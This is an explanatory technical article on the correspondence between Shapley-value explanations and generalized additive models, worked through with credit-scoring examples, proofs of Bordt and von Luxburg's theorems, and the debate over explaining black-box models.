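# The correspondence between interpretable models and post-hoc explanations of black boxes

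## What are glassbox models and post-hoc explanations, and what would it mean for them to be equivalent?

A glassbox model is a predictive model whose structure a person can read, such as a short decision tree or a sum of a few curves, one for each input. A black box is a model that outsiders cannot read in this way, either because the function is too complicated or because its owner keeps it secret. A post-hoc explanation is an account of a model's behaviour that a separate procedure computes after training, without changing the model. Researchers have developed many such procedures for black boxes. One of the most widely used gives each input a number, called its Shapley value, as its share of a single prediction.

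*From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back* (Bordt and von Luxburg, 2023) proves a correspondence between Shapley values, which are used as post-hoc explanations, and generalized additive models, a class of glassbox models. Textbooks and tutorials mostly treat glassbox models and post-hoc explanations as competing approaches. The significance of the result depends on what "correspondence" means, because the word can cover claims of very different strength.

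The running example is a credit score. A lender has a row of facts, called features, about each applicant, such as income, missed payments and the age of the oldest account. It uses its record of past loans to train a function $f$ that turns a row $x = (x_1, \dots, x_d)$ into a score. The lender can restrict $f$ to a readable form from the start, or it can let the training algorithm build whatever predicts best, perhaps an ensemble of several hundred decision trees, and explain individual scores afterwards.

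### Additive models

A generalized additive model (GAM) of order 1 is a constant plus one function per feature:

$$f(x) = f_\emptyset + f_1(x_1) + \dots + f_d(x_d).$$

The $f_i$ are the model's component functions, and they may bend in any way the data suggest. What the formula rules out is that the effect of income should depend on the number of missed payments. A GAM of order 2 allows this, because it adds functions of pairs, $f_{ij}(x_i, x_j)$. A joint effect that no sum of functions of fewer features can reproduce is an interaction. In general, a GAM of order $n$ is any function of the form

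$$f(x) = \sum_{S \subseteq \{1,\dots,d\},\ |S| \le n} f_S(x_S),$$

where $S$ runs over the sets of at most $n$ features and $x_S$ is the part of the row that belongs to $S$.

Order 1 counts as readable because a page of plots contains the whole model. To score an applicant by hand, a person reads the height of each curve at the applicant's value and adds the heights to the constant. Enouen and Liu (2025), in *INSTASHAP*, extend this reasoning to order 2, since a heatmap can display a function of two features. Twenty features give twenty curves and up to 190 heatmaps, so a model of order 2 is readable only if it uses few pairs. Bordt and von Luxburg note that people often accept order 3 as well, though a function of three features needs a stack of heatmaps. At $n = d$ the definition excludes nothing, because every function is a GAM of order $d$ with itself as the only component.

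The components can be complex inside. *Enhancing ML Models Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (2025) describes a common training method, the explainable boosting machine, which cycles through the features many times, fitting a small single-feature tree to the remaining errors at each step. Laub, Pho and Wong (2025), in *An Interpretable Deep Learning Model for General Insurance Pricing*, give each feature and each pair its own neural network. People can't interpret the weights in those networks, but they don't need to, because each network takes only one or two inputs and its output can be plotted.

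The same function can be written as a sum of components in more than one way. In a model of order 1 this is harmless. For example, adding 10 to the income curve and subtracting 10 from the constant leaves the function unchanged. The ambiguity is more serious in models with pair terms. The product $x_1 x_2$ is a pure pair term, but it also equals $(x_1 - a)(x_2 - b) + b x_1 + a x_2 - ab$ for any nonzero numbers $a$ and $b$, and in that form each feature has an effect of its own. So anyone who claims that an explanation returns "the" component functions of a model with interactions has to specify the convention that determines them. One such convention is functional ANOVA, which imposes conditions on the averages of the components.

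### Shapley values and the three ways to leave a feature out

Lloyd Shapley devised his value in 1953 to divide the winnings of a cooperative game among its players. In an explanation the features are the players and the prediction is what they divide. The method needs a value function $v(S)$, a rule for what the model's output is when one knows only the features in $S$. It then reveals the applicant's features one at a time, records how much the output moves at each step, and averages over all possible orders. For feature $i$ this comes to

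$$\phi_i(x) = \sum_{S \subseteq \{1,\dots,d\} \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr].$$

The fraction is the share of the $d!$ orders in which exactly the features in $S$ come before $i$. In any order, adding the features one at a time changes the value from $v(\emptyset)$, when no features are known, to the full prediction $f(x)$, so the Shapley values sum to $f(x) - v(\emptyset)$. This property is called efficiency. Under the two value functions that average over applicants, $v(\emptyset)$ is the average prediction.

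The formula does not specify $v$. A model trained on complete rows cannot score an incomplete one, so the missing entries must be filled in. The baseline value function takes them from one fixed reference row $r$, which gives $v(S) = f(x_S, r_{\bar S})$, where $\bar S$ is the set of features outside $S$. The interventional value function, sometimes called marginal, draws them from their own distribution, regardless of the known entries, and averages the model's outputs: $v(S) = \mathbb{E}[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})]$. The observational, or conditional, value function averages only over applicants who share the known entries: $v(S) = \mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S]$.

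A small linear score shows the difference. Let

$$f = 500 + 2 \times \text{income} - 40 \times \text{missed payments},$$

with income in thousands of dollars. The average applicant earns 50 and has missed one payment, so the average score is 560. The applicant in question earns 40, has missed three payments, and scores 460. Suppose also that poorer applicants miss more payments: those who earn 40 have missed 1.5 on average, and those who have missed three earn 44 on average. The reference row for the baseline has an income of 50 and a clean record.

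| Value function | Nothing known | Income known | Missed payments known | Both known | Shapley value of income | Shapley value of missed payments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 600 | 580 | 480 | 460 | −20 | −120 |
| Interventional | 560 | 540 | 480 | 460 | −20 | −80 |
| Observational | 560 | 520 | 468 | 460 | −24 | −76 |

In the interventional row, income moves the score from 560 to 540 if it comes first and from 480 to 460 if it comes second. Both steps are −20. This holds for every linear model $f(x) = b + \sum_j w_j x_j$, with any number of features. Filling in a missing feature from its own distribution puts $w_j \mathbb{E}[x_j]$ in place of $w_j x_j$, so revealing feature $i$ changes the output by the same amount whatever one already knows, and

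$$\phi_i(x) = w_i\,(x_i - \mathbb{E}[x_i]).$$

Income contributes $2 \times (40 - 50) = -20$, and missed payments contribute $-40 \times (3 - 1) = -80$. These sum to −100, the gap between this applicant's score and the average.

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced SHAP, the use of Shapley values to explain single predictions, and already noted this formula, with credit to earlier work by Štrumbelj and Kononenko. They assume independent features, because they define SHAP through the observational value function and need independence to get from there to the interventional one. Anyone who starts from the interventional value function can drop the assumption, since the average of a linear function depends only on the means. (Their corollary also gives the constant term as $b$, which fits efficiency only when the weighted means cancel,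 as they do if every feature has mean zero. In the example the constant has to be 560, not 500.)

The same paper contains a uniqueness theorem that people sometimes rely on too heavily. Lundberg and Lee showed that Shapley values are the only attributions that add up to the prediction, give nothing to an absent feature, and never fall when the model changes but a feature's contribution stays the same or grows. But *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) stresses that the theorem takes the value function as given. All three rows of the table satisfy the theorem's conditions, yet they disagree about how much the missed payments count against the applicant. From here on, SHAP means the interventional version, which the popular Kernel SHAP algorithm approximates.

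Plotting every applicant's income attribution against their income gives points on a straight line with slope 2 that crosses zero at an income of 50. This line is the model's income term shifted down by 100. For a linear model, then, the post-hoc explanation and the glassbox contain the same information about income, apart from a constant.

### Rudin's case against explaining black boxes

The most prominent argument for giving up post-hoc explanation comes from *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018). Rudin uses "explanation" to mean a separate model that imitates most of the black box's behaviour. She argues that a completely faithful imitation "would equal the original model", so the original could be discarded. An explanation of a genuine black box must therefore be wrong somewhere. Even if it agrees with 90% of the black box's predictions,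 she argues, a person who receives an explanation cannot tell whether theirs is among the 10% that are wrong.

Rudin also argues that an imitation can match a black box's predictions but misrepresent how it makes them. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model with race among its inputs to the scores of COMPAS, a proprietary tool for predicting whether a defendant will reoffend, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that age and criminal history correlate with race, so a model that never uses race can appear to depend on it. She would rather call such results "summary statistics" of predictions than explanations. The same objection applies to observational Shapley values, because they can give weight to a feature that the model ignores if it carries information about one that the model uses.

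Rudin argues that lenders can usually use an interpretable model instead of a black box, at least when the data are tables of meaningful features. The 2018 FICO Explainable ML Challenge asked entrants to build a black box that predicts credit default and then explain it. A team that included Rudin submitted an additive model instead and won a prize, and she reports no difference in performance between the interpretable and the explained models. She suspects that such cases are common, because a finite dataset often allows many different models with nearly equal accuracy, and a large collection of them probably includes an interpretable one.

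Other evidence from credit scoring is less favourable to her. *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (2026) cites a 2015 benchmark of 41 classifiers in which ensembles consistently gained 3 to 5 points of AUC, a measure of how well a score separates those who default from those who repay. But the traditional baseline in this field is logistic regression, which cannot fit curves, so some of the gain may come from fitting curves, which a GAM can also do. That would be consistent with the tests in *Enhancing ML Models Interpretability for Credit Scoring*, where explainable boosting machines performed about as well as XGBoost, a standard ensemble of boosted trees.

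The fidelity argument is sound for models that imitate a black box, but it does not carry over unchanged to Shapley values. A SHAP explanation of one score is a short list of numbers, and by the efficiency property, those numbers plus the average always equal the score exactly, so there is no share of cases where the explanation gets the score wrong. But the list may not show how the score would change if the applicant were different. Rudin also grants that if an explanation were wholly faithful, the original model would have been interpretable all along. Lundberg and Lee similarly write that the best explanation of a simple model is the model itself. The two camps therefore agree about simple models, and the linear score supports their view.

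Defenders of post-hoc methods mostly concede that explanations of complex models are imperfect but argue that they are useful anyway. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), who are themselves doubtful, write in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* that the usual attraction is that the methods apply to any model, so a lender need not give up accuracy to use them. Sullivan (2024) argues in *SIDEs* that strict truth is the wrong standard because the natural sciences routinely rely on deliberate distortions, and that the task is to separate legitimate idealizations from deceptive explanations. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) recommends carefully bounding the explanations and validating them empirically rather than abandoning them.

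Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2025), in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*, cite experiments with mixed results. In one, radiologists identified lung lesions 4.7 percentage points more accurately when the system highlighted the image regions that had influenced its output than when they had the black box alone. In another, explanations helped users predict how a model's output would respond to changed inputs. In a third, explanations left human-AI teams worse off than no explanation at all. These results are little evidence for or against equivalence, because highlighting regions of an X-ray is quite different from computing Shapley values for a loan, and an explanation can help people on average without being faithful to the model. Even a perfectly faithful explanation of a reliable model would not automatically show the lender why people default. Oh and Jin (2026), in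 *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, treat that step from the model to the world as an inference that needs its own justification.

### Recovery, representation, the converse and approximation

Recovery is the claim that an explanation of an additive model returns that model's component functions, up to constants. The linear score is the simplest case. Bordt and von Luxburg proved recovery for GAMs under the interventional value function, as long as the explanation includes interaction terms up to the order of the model. For a lender who owns a GAM, recovery is mainly a check on the software, since the lender can plot the component functions directly. It could be more useful to an outsider who can query a secret model but cannot inspect it. Rudin remarks that COMPAS, judging by its documentation, would be interpretable if it were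 not proprietary.

The claim of representation holds for any model. Once the value function is fixed, there is exactly one corresponding way to write the model as a sum of component functions, one for each subset of features. Bordt and von Luxburg call this sum the Shapley-GAM, and the Shapley values are weighted sums of its components. A random forest has such a representation just as a linear score does, but that doesn't make the forest readable. With twenty features, the sum can have $2^{20}$ terms, a little over a million, and the explanation of a single score combines them into twenty numbers.

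The outsider examining the secret model wants to infer from explanations of a certain form that the model is additive. Neither recovery nor representation implies this converse. Suppose two lenders score applicants on income and savings, each measured as a signed distance from the population average, and suppose the two features are independent. One lender uses the sum $x_1 + x_2$ and the other the product $x_1 x_2$. For both lenders, the average score is 0, an applicant two units above average on both features scores 4, and SHAP attributes 2 to each feature. The outsider therefore cannot tell from this one explanation whether the model has no interactions or is purely an interaction.

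Explanations for every possible applicant, by contrast, can show that a model is additive. If the attribution of income depends only on income, and likewise for every other feature, then by efficiency the score equals its average plus a sum of functions of one feature each. Günther and colleagues conjecture more broadly that a function with useful local explanations at all data points must already be simple. This is close to Rudin's point about fidelity, but in a form one could try to prove.

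Approximation is the loosest of the claims. Lundberg and Lee define an explanation model as "any interpretable approximation of the original model". The strong form of the claim is that the explanation is the nearest interpretable model, which depends on how distance is measured. Lundberg and Lee showed that the Shapley values for one applicant are the coefficients of a weighted linear regression whose data points are the subsets of that applicant's features that might be revealed. LIME, an older explanation method, also fits a linear model around a single input, but its designers chose the weights by rule of thumb, and it generally gives different coefficients. Training a GAM to imitate the black box means measuring the error over the whole population of applicants. Even the nearest model may be a poor approximation. For the lender who multiplies income by savings, the additive model with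 the smallest average squared error gives every applicant the same score.

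## How does a Shapley explanation turn any model into a sum of main effects and interactions?

One can write a function with interactions as a sum of component functions in more than one way, as with the product $x_1x_2$ in the previous section. Hiabu, Meyer and Wright (2023), in *Unifying local and global model explanations by functional decomposition*, use a small function that shows how far the versions can differ:

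$$f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 + x_2 + 2x_1x_2.$$

Suppose a lender scores applicants with the formula $x_1 + x_2 + 2x_1x_2$, where $x_1$ is income and $x_2$ is savings, both in standard deviations from the population average. The formula appears to contain an effect of income, an effect of savings and an interaction. We can also write it as $2(x_1 + \tfrac12)(x_2 + \tfrac12) - \tfrac12$, which is a constant plus one interaction, with no separate effect of either feature. Both versions are correct. We can add any function of income to the income component and subtract it from the interaction without changing the score, because the interaction can be any function of income and savings.

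So we can't say how much income alone adds to the score until we choose a rule for dividing the function into components. A Shapley explanation already contains such a rule, because it requires a value function, and the value function determines every component.

### From a value function to component functions

The rule is that the components built only from known features should add up to whatever the value function gives when one knows those features:

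$$v(S) = \sum_{L \subseteq S} f_L(x_L) \quad \text{for every set } S.$$

One can solve these equations from the bottom up. With nothing known, only the constant is left, so $f_\emptyset = v(\emptyset)$. With one feature known, $f_1 = v(\{1\}) - v(\emptyset)$. With two,

$$f_{12} = v(\{1,2\}) - v(\{1\}) - v(\{2\}) + v(\emptyset).$$

The last term is there because subtracting both single-feature values removes the constant twice. For three features the same bookkeeping subtracts the three pair values, adds back the three single-feature values and subtracts the constant. The general solution is an alternating sum:

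$$f_S(x_S) = \sum_{L \subseteq S} (-1)^{|S|-|L|}\, v(L).$$

In combinatorics, this is the Möbius transform of $v$. Game theorists call $f_S$ the Harsanyi dividend of the group $S$, after John Harsanyi's 1963 work. It is the part of the total that the members of $S$ create jointly and no smaller group among them creates. The sum of these components is the Shapley-GAM.

In the previous section, the linear credit score $500 + 2 \times \text{income} - 40 \times \text{missed payments}$ gave the applicant 460 against an average of 560. Under the interventional value function, the score was 540 with only income known and 480 with only missed payments known. The income component is therefore −20, the missed-payments component is −80, and the interaction is $460 - 540 - 480 + 560 = 0$, as it should be for a linear model. Under the observational value function, the scores with one feature known were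 520 and 468, so the components are −40 and −92, and the interaction is +32. Both decompositions add up to 460 when the average is included. In the observational one, low income and missed payments each predict the other, so their separate effects overlap, and the +32 corrects for the double counting.

### One decomposition for each value function

Bordt and von Luxburg require a value function to be subset-compliant, which means that it meets two conditions. When all features are known, it must equal the model's output, so $v(\{1,\dots,d\}) = f(x)$. And $v(S)$ may depend only on the applicant's values for the features in $S$. The baseline, interventional and observational value functions all qualify. A value function would fail if it filled in a missing savings figure from the twenty applicants most similar to this one in every respect, including savings. Then $v(\{\text{income}\})$ would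 change with the applicant's savings, and nobody could plot the income component as a curve against income.

By their Theorem 4, the alternating sum for any subset-compliant value function yields component functions $f_S(x_S)$ that add up to the model $f$. Theorem 7 is the converse. Given any functional decomposition of $f$ with components $g_S$, the value function $v(S) = \sum_{L \subseteq S} g_L$ is subset-compliant, and its Shapley-GAM is that same decomposition. Together, the theorems give a one-to-one correspondence between subset-compliant value functions and functional decompositions of $f$.

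The proofs rest on one fact about counting: a nonempty set has as many subsets of even size as of odd size. (Pick one element, and pair each subset that lacks it with the same subset plus that element.)

To prove Theorem 4, we add up all the components. Each value $v(L)$ appears once for every set $S$ that contains $L$, with a plus sign if $S$ has an even number of features outside $L$ and a minus sign if it has an odd number. These terms cancel unless $L$ is the full set of features, so the sum equals the value for the full set, which is $f(x)$ by the first condition. By the second condition, $f_S$ depends only on the features in $S$, since its formula uses only values $v(L)$ with $L$ inside $S$. Adding up only the components for subsets of $S$ gives $v(S)$ by the same cancellation, so no information about the value function is lost.

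Theorem 7 follows from substituting $v(S) = \sum_{L \subseteq S} g_L$ into the alternating sum. Each $g_T$ appears once for every set between $T$ and $S$, again with alternating signs, so all terms cancel except $g_S$. Bordt and von Luxburg's own proof of Theorem 4 is longer because they reach the decomposition through n-Shapley values, their family of explanations with interaction terms.

Because of this match, a dispute over which value function is right is also a dispute over which decomposition is right. The match does not settle the dispute, because bad choices also satisfy the theorem's conditions. For example, one decomposition puts the entire model into the component of order $d$. The matching value function is zero unless all $d$ features are known, so the Shapley formula gives every feature the same attribution, $f(x)/d$, for any model. This value function is subset-compliant, but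 its explanations are worthless. Any reason to prefer the interventional or the observational value function must come from outside the theorem.

Bordt and von Luxburg write that, for one fixed applicant, Theorem 4 applies a result on set functions that Michel Grabisch published in 1997. Subset compliance adds a connection between applicants. One can compute dividends for each person separately, and the condition ensures that people with the same income get the same income component, so the separate numbers form a function of income. Gevaert and Saeys (2024), in *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition*, later put the same idea in terms of removing features. They require that a function no longer depend on features after removing them, and that removing nothing leave it unchanged. They show that every valid additive decomposition comes from some removal rule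 of this kind, and they extend the link to methods outside the Shapley family, such as permutation importance.

### Why each interaction is divided equally

Take any one of the orders over which the Shapley value averages, and suppose that the features in $S$ are already known and feature $i$ comes next. The value function changes by

$$v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S) = \sum_{T \subseteq S} f_{T \cup \{i\}},$$

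an identity that *Tractable Shapley Values and Interactions via Tensor Networks* (2025) uses for a similar derivation. The right-hand side consists of the components that contain $i$ and otherwise only features already known. An interaction therefore enters the running total at the moment when the last of its features appears, and that last feature gets all of it. In a random order, each member of a group is equally likely to come last. Averaged over all orders, each member gets an equal share:

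$$\phi_i(x) = \sum_{S \ni i} \frac{f_S(x_S)}{|S|} = f_i + \frac12 \sum_{j \ne i} f_{ij} + \dots + \frac1d f_{1 \dots d}.$$

For the linear score under the observational value function, the interaction of +32 splits equally between income and missed payments. Income gets $-40 + 16 = -24$ and missed payments get $-92 + 16 = -76$, the same Shapley values as those found earlier by averaging over orders.

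Herren, Hahn and Alcantara (2022), in *Statistical Aspects of SHAP*, reach the formula for three features by direct arithmetic. Feature 1 can enter after nobody, after feature 2, after feature 3 or after both, and the Shapley weights of these cases are one third, one sixth, one sixth and one third. So

$$\phi_1 = \tfrac13 f_1 + \tfrac16 (f_1 + f_{12}) + \tfrac16 (f_1 + f_{13}) + \tfrac13 (f_1 + f_{12} + f_{13} + f_{123}),$$

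and collecting terms leaves $f_1 + \tfrac12(f_{12} + f_{13}) + \tfrac13 f_{123}$. In a revision of August 2026 they also separate two claims that earlier versions had run together: the split into dividends holds for any joint distribution of the features, but the dividends are functional ANOVA effects only if one computes the averages as though the features were independent.

When a model has no interactions beyond pairs, the formula gives a shortcut for computing Shapley values. A feature that comes first contributes $f_i$ alone, and one that comes last contributes $f_i$ plus all of its pair interactions. The Shapley value is exactly the average of the two, so we can skip the orders that place the feature anywhere else. Herren and colleagues show that the sampling scheme in the SHAP software benefits from this, because it begins with the sets of one feature and the sets that lack one feature.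 For such a model with twenty features, those 40 sets, the empty set and the full set are enough, instead of about a million sets.

Several people arrived at equal division independently. *Top-$k$ Retrieval Leaves Memory Value Undetermined* (2026) traces it to Harsanyi. Bordt and von Luxburg credit Grabisch's 1997 paper for the version with a single value function, and say that Herren and Hahn, Hiabu and colleagues, and Keevers (in a 2020 technical report) rediscovered it. Hiabu and colleagues prove it with an argument from Shapley's 1953 paper. They treat each component as a game whose value is $f_S$ if all of $S$ is present and zero otherwise. The members of $S$ are interchangeable in this game, so they must get equal amounts, and features outside $S$ contribute nothing, so they get nothing. The Shapley values of a sum of games are the sums of the games' Shapley values, so adding up the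 components gives the formula.

The equal shares come from Shapley's weights and would be different under another attribution rule. The Banzhaf value, an alternative from voting theory, averages a feature's contribution over all subsets with equal weight. *Top-$k$ Retrieval Leaves Memory Value Undetermined* gives the Banzhaf shares of the same dividends as one half for each member of a pair but only a quarter for each member of a triple, which leaves a quarter of every three-way interaction unassigned. Without interactions, all such averaging rules give each feature $f_i$, so the choice between them can matter only when the decomposition contains interactions. Even a linear model can have interactions under the observational value function, as the +32 above shows.

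### Reaching the same components without game theory

Hiabu and colleagues approach the interventional case from the other direction. They start with the decomposition and look for a condition that makes it unique. Their condition, which they call marginal identification, is that for every nonempty set $S$ of features,

$$\sum_{T \cap S \neq \emptyset} \int f_T(x_T)\, p_S(x_S)\, dx_S = 0,$$

where $p_S$ is the distribution of the features in $S$ (in practice, an estimate of it). Take $S$ to be income alone. The condition concerns the income component and every interaction that involves income. If one averages all of these over the population's incomes while holding the other features fixed, the total must be zero. The individual components need not average to zero, as long as they offset one another.

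Averaging the whole model over the features in $S$ removes every component that involves those features and leaves the sum of the components built from the other features. The interventional value function treats unknown features the same way, averaging the model over them regardless of the values of the rest. Marginal identification therefore gives the same system of equations that led to the Möbius transform, with the same solution. Hiabu and colleagues prove that this solution exists and is unique for any fitted model, and note that it is the Harsanyi dividend.

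This route also connects the components to partial dependence plots, which Jerome Friedman introduced in 2001 and which many analysts already draw. To make one for income, the lender sets every applicant's income to 40, leaves all their other features alone, averages the model's scores, and repeats this for other incomes. The height of the curve at 40 is $v(\{\text{income}\})$ under the interventional value function, so

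$$\text{partial dependence of } x_k = f_\emptyset + f_k(x_k).$$

The main effect of a feature is its partial dependence plot shifted down by the average prediction. In the linear example, the plot has height 540 at an income of 40, and subtracting the average of 560 gives −20. The partial dependence surface of two features is the constant plus both main effects and their interaction. An analyst who has plotted partial dependence for each feature therefore already has the first-order part of the interventional Shapley-GAM.

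Hiabu and colleagues suggest that this makes game theory unnecessary. That is true for the components, since someone could derive them just by looking for a decomposition that agrees with partial dependence plots. The case is weaker for the attributions. One may define a SHAP value as $\phi_i = \sum_{S \ni i} f_S/|S|$, but one still needs a reason to split a joint effect equally, and the usual reason is Shapley's symmetry requirement.

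The components are often more informative than the attributions they add up to. Two people with the same income always have the same income component, whereas their SHAP values for income can differ if the model contains interactions. Hiabu and colleagues trained boosted trees to predict bicycle rentals and found that SHAP values varied widely even among observations from the same hour of the day. The decomposition showed an hourly main effect with peaks at commuting times. Working-day status had no main effect but interacted strongly with the hour, with more rentals on working mornings and fewer around noon and at night. A three-way interaction showed that the joint effect of hour and temperature was stronger on days off.

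An analyst can also use the components to edit the model in ways that dropping a feature and retraining cannot. In one simulation, men worked 40 hours a week on average and women 30, and salary was one unit per hour plus 20 for being male. The trained model predicted a median gap of 29.79 between men and women. Retraining without the sex feature left the gap at 29.79, because working hours largely revealed a person's sex. Deleting every component that involved sex reduced it to 10.57, close to the 10 units that the difference in hours would produce. This result supports a causal interpretation only if sex influences hours in the way assumed in the simulation.

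### An applicant whose income seems not to matter

We can now fully decompose the function $x_1 + x_2 + 2x_1x_2$ from the start of this section. Income and savings have mean zero and variance one, and Hiabu and colleagues give them a correlation of 0.3. The applicant's income is one standard deviation above average and their savings are 0.7 below, so $x = (1, -0.7)$ and the score is $1 - 0.7 - 1.4 = -1.1$.

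The average score is $2\,\mathbb{E}[X_1X_2] = 2 \times 0.3 = 0.6$. If only income is known, the interventional value function averages over savings, whose mean is zero, and both $x_2$ and $2x_1x_2$ vanish. That leaves $v(\{1\}) = x_1$, and in the same way $v(\{2\}) = x_2$. The alternating sum then gives every component:

| Known features | Value function | At this applicant | Component function | At this applicant |
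|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0.6$ | 0.6 | $f_\emptyset = 0.6$ | 0.6 |
| Income | $x_1$ | 1.0 | $f_1 = x_1 - 0.6$ | 0.4 |
| Savings | $x_2$ | −0.7 | $f_2 = x_2 - 0.6$ | −1.3 |
| Both | $x_1 + x_2 + 2x_1x_2$ | −1.1 | $f_{12} = 2x_1x_2 + 0.6$ | −0.8 |

The four components add up to −1.1. Under marginal identification, the averages of different components can offset each other. Here, the income component averages −0.6 over the population, and the interaction averages +0.6 over income with savings held fixed.

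Half of the interaction goes to each feature, so

$$\phi_1 = 0.4 - 0.4 = 0, \qquad \phi_2 = -1.3 - 0.4 = -1.7.$$

These add up to the gap between the score and the average, as they must. Income's attribution is zero because the main effect of a high income raised the score by 0.4 and income's share of the interaction lowered it by the same amount. A person who reads only the attributions would wrongly conclude that income played no part in this score. With savings fixed at −0.7, the model reduces to $-0.7 - 0.4x_1$, so an applicant with the same savings and an average income would have scored −0.7 instead of −1.1.

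An interaction can cancel a main effect even when the features are independent, though Hiabu and colleagues present this as a problem that arises when correlation and interaction combine. The correlation does help make the attribution exactly zero at this point, since $\phi_1 = x_1 + x_1x_2 - 0.3$. But with independent features, an applicant at $(1, -1)$ has an income component of 1 and an interaction of −2, and the attribution of income is again zero.

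Plotting attributions for many applicants would reveal that income matters to the model, though it would not correct the misleading zero in this applicant's explanation. The usual SHAP importance score averages the absolute value of $\phi_i$ over applicants, which means that main effects and interactions can cancel within each applicant before the averaging begins. Hiabu and colleagues suggest taking the absolute value of each component's share first. For this applicant, income would then count for $0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8$ instead of 0. They concede that this measure does not yet have a theoretical justification of its own. (Their formula for the usual score in this example subtracts the interaction's share where it should add it.)

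### Why the Shapley-GAM is not a readable model

Theorem 4 holds for every function, so having a Shapley-GAM does not indicate how simple a model is. The Shapley-GAM may use components of every order up to $d$, and a GAM of order $d$ can be any function.

Bordt and von Luxburg plotted the decompositions of several trained models, most of them on datasets with ten features, where a full decomposition has 1,024 components. A GAM without interactions had only main effects. A random forest that predicted income from census data depended on interactions of very high order, and boosted trees and nearest-neighbour classifiers also depended on interactions, to a degree that varied by dataset. Their extreme example is a checkerboard in $k$ dimensions, whose output is 0 or 1 depending on the colour of the square. If every row has equally many squares of each colour, knowing fewer than $k$ coordinates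 does not help one guess the colour. Apart from a constant, the decomposition then has a single component of order $k$, which is the checkerboard again, so the decomposition is exact but does not help a reader who could not understand the original function.

Some models need far fewer than $2^d$ components. Hiabu and colleagues decompose a sum of trees one tree at a time. If one tree uses features 1 and 2 and another uses features 3, 4 and 5, they need only 10 averages instead of 31. A tree of depth 3 tests at most three features on the way to any prediction, so an ensemble of such trees has no interactions above order 3. With twenty features, this still allows 1,350 components besides the constant, and 1,140 of them are functions of three features. A person could read such a model only if nearly all of these components were zero or negligible.

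Discarding the higher-order components of the decomposition shortens it, but the remaining components no longer add up to the prediction. Shapley-based explanations keep the total correct by moving the higher-order components into the lower-order ones, as *Functional Decomposition and Shapley Interactions for Interpreting Survival Models* (2026) describes for models whose predictions change over time. Ordinary SHAP values go furthest, folding interactions of every order into one number per feature. The result for a single applicant looks like a GAM of order 1, with a constant and one term for each feature. But in a GAM the term for income is a curve that holds for everybody, while the SHAP value for income may change whenever any other feature does.

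A model with high-order interactions may still be understandable in some other way. Bordt and von Luxburg point out that one can explain a nearest-neighbour classifier by showing the few past cases that decided the prediction, even though its Shapley-GAM is full of interactions. A lender could tell an applicant which earlier borrowers the model compared them with, and that might be a perfectly good explanation, though not an additive one.

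## When do Shapley explanations return an additive model exactly?

An ordinary SHAP value is the sum of a feature's main effect and its share of each interaction that involves it. If the model has no interactions, only the main effect remains. Under the interventional value function, the SHAP value then equals the model's own component function for that feature, up to a constant.

### The proof for models without interactions

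Suppose that a lender's score is a GAM of order 1,

$$f(x) = c + g_1(x_1) + \dots + g_d(x_d),$$

and that we know only the features in $S$. The average of a sum is the sum of the averages, so the interventional value function is

$$v(S) = c + \sum_{k \in S} g_k(x_k) + \sum_{k \notin S} \mathbb{E}[g_k(X_k)].$$

Revealing one more feature $j$ replaces its average by its actual value and leaves every other term alone:

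$$v(S \cup \{j\}) - v(S) = g_j(x_j) - \mathbb{E}[g_j(X_j)].$$

The right-hand side is the same for every $S$. The Shapley value averages this difference over all orders of revealing the features, and the average of a constant is that constant. Therefore

$$\phi_j(x) = g_j(x_j) - \mathbb{E}[g_j(X_j)].$$

If we plot the SHAP values for income against income, we get the lender's income curve, moved up or down so that it averages zero over the population. The earlier formula for linear models is the special case $g_j(x_j) = w_j x_j$.

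As in the linear case, the features do not need to be independent. The term $\mathbb{E}[g_j(X_j)]$ depends only on the distribution of feature $j$, so the result would hold even if income and savings were perfectly correlated. The baseline value function gives the same curve, shifted by $g_j(r_j)$ instead of the average.

Software replaces the population with a background dataset of perhaps a hundred rows. The same algebra works for an average over those rows, so a small or unrepresentative background dataset shifts each curve up or down without changing its shape, as long as the software uses the same rows throughout. In models with interactions, the background rows also affect the shape of the main effects.

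SHAP recovers the height of the curve rather than its slope. Suppose the income curve is a step function that rises by 15 points at an income of 30 and by another 10 at 45. Its slope is zero almost everywhere, so a gradient-based method would assign income no effect for most applicants, while the SHAP values change at each step. Bordt and von Luxburg use this to show, contrary to a common belief about local explanations, that a Shapley value depends on the applicant's own feature values but not on how the model behaves for slightly different applicants.

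The proof also works for a single additive feature in a model whose other features interact. If $f(x) = g_j(x_j) + h(\text{the other features})$, then revealing feature $j$ does not change the average of $h$, however complicated $h$ is. Mayer (2022), in *SHAP for additively modeled features in a boosted trees model*, proves a version of this for ensembles of boosted trees in which each tree either splits only on feature $j$ or never splits on it. A tree that never uses feature $j$ gives it a SHAP value of zero, and a tree that uses only feature $j$ gives it the tree's whole contribution. Summed over the trees, the SHAP values of feature $j$ therefore match its partial dependence plot up to a constant.

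TreeSHAP, a fast algorithm for tree models, has two main variants, interventional and path-dependent, and Mayer's result covers both. The path-dependent variant needs no background dataset because it weights each tree's branches by how many training rows went down them. The proof requires that no tree use feature $j$ together with other features. An analyst can guarantee this by limiting every tree to one split or by setting interaction constraints, which popular boosting libraries offer. A lender could use these constraints to keep the effect of one feature, such as the applicant's age, readable while the other features interact freely.

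### Checks on trained models

The theorem concerns exact Shapley values, so Bordt and von Luxburg tested whether Kernel SHAP, which approximates them, also recovers an additive model. They trained a GAM without interactions on Folktables Travel, a dataset of 133,549 people from the 2016 census data for California. The model predicts from ten personal characteristics whether someone commutes for more than 20 minutes. They then ran the default Kernel SHAP software on the model's decision function. For POWPUMA, a code for the area where a person works, the model's curve was a step function and the SHAP values lay almost exactly on it. They plotted only this feature and did not report the size of the error, so the check is more of an illustration than a test.

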